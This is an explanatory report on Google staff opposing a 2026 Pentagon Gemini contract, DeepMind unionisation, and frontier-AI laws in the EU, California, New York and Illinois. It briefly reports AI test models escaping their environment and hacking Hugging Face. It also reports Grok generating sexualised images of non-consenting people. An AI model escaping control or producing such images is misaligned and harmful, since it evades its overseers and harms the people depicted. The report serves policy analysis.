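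Google staff began to organise two months before the classified contract. In February 2026 about 800 of them signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and more than 100 DeepMind employees separately demanded that nobody use the lab's work for weapons. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work (L'Orient Today, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*). They argued that Google could not enforce any limits on the military's use of Gemini because it could not see what happened on networks cut off from the internet.

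Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | Analysis of drone video | A general-purpose model for any lawful government purpose |
| Signatures against | About 4,000 | About 600, later about 1,000 |
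| Rough share of the workforce | 4.7 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Known resignations in protest | At least 12 | Three |
| Time left to influence the decision | Months before renewal | Hours |
| Result | Contract lapsed | Contract signed |

The shares assume that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and 190,000 in early 2026.

### What the 2026 contract allows

Google agreed that the Pentagon could use Gemini for any lawful purpose. In the contract, both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. But Google cannot veto lawful government decisions. It must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google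 signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said the "should not" wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against mass surveillance of Americans and Google's gave none. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished clauses may weaken that guarantee.

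The duty to change filters may matter more than the missing guarantee. On Bullock's reading, if Google trained Gemini to refuse to pick targets from a video feed, the government could make Google remove that refusal as long as the use was lawful. Google therefore gave up both binding limits in the contract and control over Gemini's built-in refusals.

Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would only get access to Gemini through an API, the interface by which other software sends requests to a model. Turner considers this misleading. Requests to an ordinary API go to the developer's servers, where the developer can check them. Turner guesses that Google instead installs Gemini on isolated military servers and sees none of the requests, which would fit the way classified networks operate (Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

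Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Reviewers knew what that project was for, but they can't weigh harms in the same way when a contract lets the military use Gemini for any lawful purpose, because Google won't know what the military does with it.

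### Testing the explanations

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since 2018. They gave no figures, and their account doesn't seem to fit DeepMind. The lab has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Turner declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. A weak job market may have discouraged ordinary engineers from signing or resigning, but it can't explain why Google ignored specialists who could easily find other work.

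Google also made it harder for staff to organise. It shut internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, according to a former employee who resigned over the project. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, said Google deleted her posts linking to articles about Project Nimbus, its Israeli cloud contract, if they contained the word "genocide" (Breese (2026), *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Google dismissed Nimbus protesters in 2024, and about a third of the April letter's signatories asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation.

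These restrictions probably account for some of the fall in signatures, but organising was still possible. Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Turner found supporters by looking at who had reacted with a heart to his messages in a DeepMind discussion channel.

Secrecy mattered mainly because it left staff little time to respond. Google never announced the contract internally, and Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat. Maven had also begun quietly, but its critics on staff could oppose a renewal that was still months away. Classification is a more lasting problem because Google's employees may never learn of a specific use to object to. Microsoft's critics, by contrast, won a concession after journalists described one unit's use of the company's cloud.

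Military AI budgets have grown enormously since Maven. The Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and its 2027 request includes $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group. Under the concession rule, a larger contested sale should be harder to stop. But even if Google earned $2 billion a year from military work, a generous guess, that would be about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's roughly $400 billion in revenue. Future military income gave Google a reason to stay in the market, but it hardly forced the company to accept whatever terms the Pentagon wanted.

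By April, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing them. Google could argue that refusing would deprive the military of little and might do the company serious harm. Turner had warned colleagues in a memo that Google would probably give way, partly because of its many government contracts and its antitrust cases. The evidence can't separate the effect of fear of punishment from the effect of rivals signing, because OpenAI's deal and Anthropic's designation came on the same day and both made signing more attractive.

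Neither can explain why Google abandoned its 2018 pledge, because Google did so a year before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. They also don't explain why Google's terms were looser than OpenAI's, since OpenAI faced the same pressures and still obtained stricter wording on surveillance. Google could presumably have asked for the same wording.

Google may have been trying to prove that it was reliable. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to depend on the company because it had dropped Maven, according to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes. Their worries grew when Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. If Google accepted loose terms to reassure them, the 2018 victory made the 2026 contract worse by the protesters' standards. No public document confirms that Google had this motive.

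Google also needed different work from its staff in 2026. In 2018, military customers wanted things that Google's engineers had not yet built, and a group of engineers reportedly refused to make a security feature the company needed for sensitive government work. By 2026 Gemini already existed, so Google could simply give the Pentagon access to it. An engineer can refuse to work on a drone tool, but she can't withhold her improvements to Gemini from the Pentagon alone.

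The dates support a change in management's policy as the main cause. The difference between the products helps explain why staff could not reverse the change. Closed forums and secrecy made the protest smaller and later than it might have been. The job-market explanation has the least evidence.

### Did scarce talent give staff leverage?

Belfield opened his 2020 paper with Hassabis's advice that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were scarce. Belfield then applied five conditions that labour economists use to judge when workers can win, and thought four of them favoured AI staff.

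| Condition | Belfield in 2020 | Google in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product needs constant upkeep and public goodwill | Favourable | Gemini still needs upkeep, but few consumers protested |
| The rules of bargaining | Unfavourable, with few unions and many non-disclosure agreements | Still unfavourable, with a lifetime ban on criticising DeepMind |
| Skilled staff are hard to replace | Favourable | Still true of leading researchers |
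| Demand for talent exceeds supply | Favourable, but uncertain in future | Still true at the top, less clear for other engineers |
| Staff are committed to acting together | Fairly favourable | About 0.5 percent signed and three are known to have resigned |

Top researchers seem to have remained scarce, although scarcity was the condition Belfield doubted most. Staff commitment fell much further. He cited a small British survey in which 16 percent of AI workers had left an employer over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers generally. Nothing close to that happened at Google, where the only publicly known protest resignations are those of Turner, who left in June; René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security; and Liguori.

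Belfield also described staff as a "veto player", meaning that military AI work could expand only if the government, management and employees all agreed. In 2026 the government and management went ahead without the employees' agreement. Employees have a veto only if enough of them will stop working, and Google had no sign that they would.

Turner thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because each team depends on a few stars. He also thought Pichai could easily break up a small group of stars by offering some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. So he tried to persuade one person, Dean, who co-led Gemini and had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons.

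Dean signed the brief supporting Anthropic, an unusual public break for a Google executive. Turner had lunch with him on 17 March and offered a 25-page plan for contract limits. It proposed a seven-member review body, led by Dean, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body would report to AI staff each year if management had overruled it. Dean didn't agree to lead it. Hassabis sent the plan to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict. Turner admits that the Pentagon would have rejected the limits, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

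Turner concluded that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have produced at least one binding clause. That is only a guess, because Google might have refused to give in. Dean left the company by early August, after the contract was in force, and has not publicly linked his departure to it. His departure therefore doesn't test Turner's theory, since a resignation puts the most pressure on a company while it can still keep the person by changing its decision.

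### The OpenAI staff threat of November 2023

AI staff with scarce skills have forced a company to reverse a decision when almost all of them acted together. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. One signer was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove Altman. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to bring him back under a mostly new board.

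The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire everyone who left. Staff could have continued the same work together there, leaving the board with almost no employees. Google's critics had no such offer, and most of the obvious alternatives to Google had also accepted Pentagon work.

OpenAI's employees were also asking for something investors wanted. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company, and other investors pressed for Altman's return. While he was gone, there was doubt about a planned share sale that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and let employees sell some of their stock. The staff were defending the value of the business and of their own shares against directors who held no equity.

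Google's protesters asked their company to give up income and risk angering the government, so investors had little reason to help them. The OpenAI case is good evidence for Belfield's claim that a company can't operate without its specialists, but weak evidence that specialists can make a company give up a profitable client, because OpenAI's staff and investors wanted the same outcome.

### The DeepMind union and the right to refuse

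Some DeepMind staff have tried to unionise instead of relying on petitions. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed its weapons pledge, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as representatives of about 1,000 employees in London.

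The CWU announced that 98 percent had voted to unionize, but only its members at DeepMind took part (Nolan (2026), *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The figure therefore can't show what most of the lab's employees wanted.

The organisers have four main demands:

- Google should stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance.
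- An independent body should oversee ethics.
- Individual employees should be able to refuse work on moral grounds.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the public body that mediates in British workplace disputes (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The unions thought managers had treated the meetings as a formality. On 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot that binds the company. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. As of 1 December staff were still waiting for the vote, which Steinhorn said would cover 1,200 people.

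The ballot became easier to win in April 2026, when the law changed to require only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Previously, at least 40 percent of everyone in the bargaining unit also had to vote in favour. In a unit of 1,000 people, a union used to need at least 400 votes, but now 151 are enough if 300 people vote. The same Act gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan (2026), *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

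Winning the ballot wouldn't force Google to discuss its military contracts. DeepMind argues that the unions may bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. British law largely supports that position, since compulsory recognition covers only those subjects unless both sides agree to more. Staff would need a voluntary agreement to gain the right to refuse such work.

Liguori won one concession from Google on staff rights. She had stopped working the day after the company announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and she resigned in October (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She then publicised the clause in DeepMind's contracts that barred employees for life from criticising the lab. In November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce it against people who criticised the company after leaving. The concession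 cost Google almost nothing in sales, but it removes one of the obstacles Belfield listed, because former employees can now describe what they saw with less fear of a lawsuit.

The right to refuse would protect employees like Liguori from choosing between their conscience and their job. If it covered only military projects, it would restrict the Pentagon very little, because most of DeepMind's contribution comes through general improvements to Gemini. The CWU has also proposed research strikes, in which members would stop working on Gemini itself. Such a strike would test Belfield's claim that AI companies need constant upkeep, if enough of the lab joined.

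## What has regulation changed at frontier AI developers?

A law can bind every developer at once, whereas Google's staff could only ask their own employer to refuse the Pentagon's terms. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable AI models. These laws have made the companies disclose more and have introduced penalties for breaking some of their promises. There is much less evidence that the laws have changed which models the companies sell, or to whom.

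### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

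A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show compliance, while those that refuse to sign must find another way to satisfy the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and impose fines. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm Cooley notes that it did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

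California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, so a model can face the EU's safety duties but not California's. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

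New York's RAISE Act now copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a tougher version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
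| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
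| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 was about $30 billion. California's largest fine would equal about 18 minutes of that revenue, while the EU's could reach $900 million. The state laws fine only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

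New York gives its regulator somewhat more control than California does. In California, a developer can choose its own reasonable timetable for sending the state summaries of certain risks, but in New York a new oversight office must agree to the timetable. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer also can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs.

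Illinois went further on verification with a law that requires a yearly audit by an independent outsider, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the bill passed with broad support.

### What the companies did differently

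Most of the safety frameworks the state laws require predate those laws. SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024 and Meta in early 2025. A developer can also meet SB 53's transparency requirement through the "system card" it already publishes with a new model. When Anthropic issued a separate framework for California in December 2025, it had been following its own safety policy for more than two years.

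Legislators argued that voluntary reports were inconsistent. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The state can now sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about it, so the company's promises are legally enforceable even where their wording is old.

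Some duties do require new conduct:

- Large developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in models they use only inside the company.
- They must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and update whoever reported one every month.
- They must explain any material change to their framework in public within 30 days.
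- Under the EU's rules, they must summarise their training data, which few had done voluntarily.

Outsiders can't judge how well companies carry out the first two, because the summaries and reports are confidential. California must publish anonymised totals of incidents and employee reports each year from 1 January 2027.

A company that has to explain changes to its framework can still weaken it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, arguing that one company's pause would help nobody if its rivals carried on. SB 53 required it only to publish and justify the new version.

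The EU code divided the companies more clearly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, rejecting the chapters on copyright and documentation, which contained more new requirements. That choice fits the pattern of companies accepting what they were already doing.

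There is little evidence that these laws have kept a model off the market. In 2024 Meta withheld from European users some of its models that handle images and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main objection was to European privacy law. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was good at finding software flaws, though no law required this. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban.

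### The hack that California's law did not cover

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these incidents triggered California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily and began rewriting its safety rules.

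The gap comes from the law's definition of a "critical safety incident." A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that steals one company's data and hurts nobody can easily fall outside all of these. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the hack did not meet the threshold.

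Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have passed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing. Lyon and Salant's model predicts this kind of reversal, because OpenAI had already suffered the embarrassment of disclosing the hack and a reporting duty would expose its rivals to similar embarrassment.

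OpenAI's proposal, though, would cover only conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. If a model escaped its test environment and was caught before it attacked anyone else, the developer might not have to report the escape.

### Enforcement so far

No fine against a frontier developer under these laws had become public by early December 2026. That is unsurprising for New York, where the law had not yet taken effect, and for the EU, which had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

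California had most of a year to enforce SB 53, and critics gave it at least one case to consider. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high", but replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous. Companies that write their own rules can leave them vague, which makes a breach harder to prove.

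The AI Office can impose far larger fines but may lack the staff to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Supporters of SB 53 would say that fines are the wrong way to judge it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own risk controls and disclose their reasoning, the government checks their claims, and later laws can rely on what it learns. On this view, the Hugging Face hack was useful because it showed legislators where the reporting threshold was too high. But they learned this from OpenAI's voluntary announcement, not from a report under the law.

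### Grok and the sexualised images

At the end of 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The episode is a rare chance to compare regulators, app stores and users, since all three could respond.

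Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same on the 11th. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on the 12th, and California's attorney general opened another on the 14th. X had first let only paying subscribers request images in public replies. On the 14th it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that X would block such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block later that month.

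Changing the product ranks high on the scale of concessions, but the change to Grok was incomplete. In early February, Reuters reporters still got it to make sexualised images of people after telling it that those people had not consented.

The app stores did less in public, though they could make an equally powerful threat. On 9 January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, but both companies kept the apps in their stores. Apple later told the senators that it had privately threatened to remove Grok unless its moderation improved. If it did, the threat probably contributed to the change, because losing all iPhone downloads would cost xAI more than losing Indonesia and Malaysia. Apple never carried out the threat, and because it was private, it gave other developers no rule to follow.

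Users leaving had the least effect. Apptopia's figures for that January showed Grok among the biggest gainers of US chatbot market share over the previous year. The people most harmed were often not Grok users, so they could not stop using it in protest. Their complaints mattered because regulators and journalists relied on them.

None of the laws for frontier developers helped stop AI from undressing strangers in photographs. SB 53 does not count this as a catastrophic risk, and the European Commission's powers under the AI Act had not yet taken effect. The Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, an older law for online platforms.

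The scandal influenced the next round of EU legislation. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit images or child abuse material. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the starting date as 2 December 2026, almost a year after the images spread. But the ban also covers the dozens of small "nudify" apps that X's own restrictions left untouched.

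According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole oversight of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions, so a similar scandal in 2027 would fall clearly to the AI Office.

### Does a law stop rivals from taking the sale?

The strongest argument for regulation is that when every developer must take the same precaution, none loses customers to rivals by taking it. Suppose four developers each earn $500 million a month, and one spends an extra month testing a new model. The delay costs it $40 million in sales from the new model. If 10 percent of its customers also move to a rival's newer model for six months, it loses another $300 million. If a law makes all four developers wait, customers have no newer model to move to, and each developer loses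 only the $40 million.

Anthropic cited the same problem when it abandoned its pause, as did Google when it signed the Pentagon contract. Florida applied the remedy in another industry when it issued an order against all makers of license plate readers.

The frontier laws provide little of this benefit, because they rarely require the same conduct from every developer. Under SB 53, each developer must follow its own framework. If one company promises eight weeks of outside testing and another promises two, releasing a model after six weeks is illegal for the first but legal for the second. This gives the first company a reason to promise less.

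The EU's rules are better here because they require every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce the risks, regardless of what it has promised. The AI Office can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Illinois's audits also apply to every large developer, though if a company's framework is weak, an audit will mostly confirm that the company follows it.

Buyers can still have alternatives when developers are regulated. The state laws don't cover models below the compute threshold, and they require only basic reporting from smaller companies. Anyone can also download an open model published abroad and run it on their own machines, and a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from its maker. The most capable models come from few suppliers, nearly all of them large companies with offices in places where they can be fined, so a shared duty could work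 unusually well for those models.

### How lobbying and delay weakened the laws

SB 53 became weaker before it passed. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires only that developers describe how they use third parties. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. At least one edit made the law stricter, lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

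New York's law changed more after it passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027 and reduced the maximum fines by 90 percent, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million at most, where the original limit was $10 million. Aligning the law with California's makes it easier for companies to comply with both, which is a legitimate aim, but it also spreads the weakest parts of California's law.

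President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and the threat of them may make legislators cautious.

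The EU has also reversed course. The Omnibus postponed its rules on "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The high-risk category includes many uses in policing, border control and biometric identification, so the delay affects the vendors in the surveillance cases more than it does OpenAI or Anthropic.

These weaknesses in regulation don't show that boycotts work better, because private pressure also fades and attracts lobbying. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's storage in seven weeks, faster than any legislature could act, but its decision didn't bind other cloud providers. SB 53 took nine months to pass and applies to every large developer, but it requires very little of them.

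### Anthropic's draft bill and the next Congress

A federal law could replace state laws, and companies have tried to shape it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the bill, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

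Independent evaluators would examine the developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made two main objections. First, evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no licence and could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Second, a court deciding whether to issue a blocking order would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

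Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. Encode had sponsored SB 53 and Anthropic had supported the bill, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

Both federal bills would override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, but not child-safety laws. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim objects that Anthropic's bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. He thinks the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and the automation of AI research are better than FRONTIER's.

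Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon plausibly explains the court requirement. After the supply chain risk designation, the company would naturally want an independent judge between itself and any official who could block its products. That safeguard is reasonable and compatible with a fairer test, in which the judge weighs the harm on both sides and gives some weight to licensed evaluators.

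Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals for a few congressional offices, saying it did not include everything the company wanted. He told critics that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a circulated draft shows what a company is asking for, so Anthropic seemed content with a weak compromise.

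Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, and his executive order shows he wants a light national standard. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stand, and New York's takes effect on 1 January. So companies that want one national rule need a deal more than supporters of the state laws do, which should help those supporters demand licensed evaluators or a stronger power to block models. Negotiations could still fail, as earlier attempts to override state AI laws did.

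### Military and surveillance uses that no law settles

The laws that bind frontier developers leave out most of the uses that caused the disputes over Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk.

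Several questions therefore remain open:

- No US statute requires a human to approve each lethal strike by an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has a directive on such weapons, and it can rewrite it.
- No general federal law stops agencies from buying Americans' location and browsing records and analysing them with AI.
- None of the frontier laws governs what a foreign army stores on an American company's cloud, as Unit 8200 did with Microsoft.
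- The EU's detailed rules for police and border agencies will not apply until December 2027.

The EU's AI Act bans companies from building face recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, which is how Clearview built its product. No US federal law does the same.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Google's Pentagon contract requires the company to help change Gemini's safety settings at the government's request. If Google promised in its published framework to keep a particular filter, and the Pentagon lawfully asked Google to remove it, California probably could not punish Google for breaking the promise.
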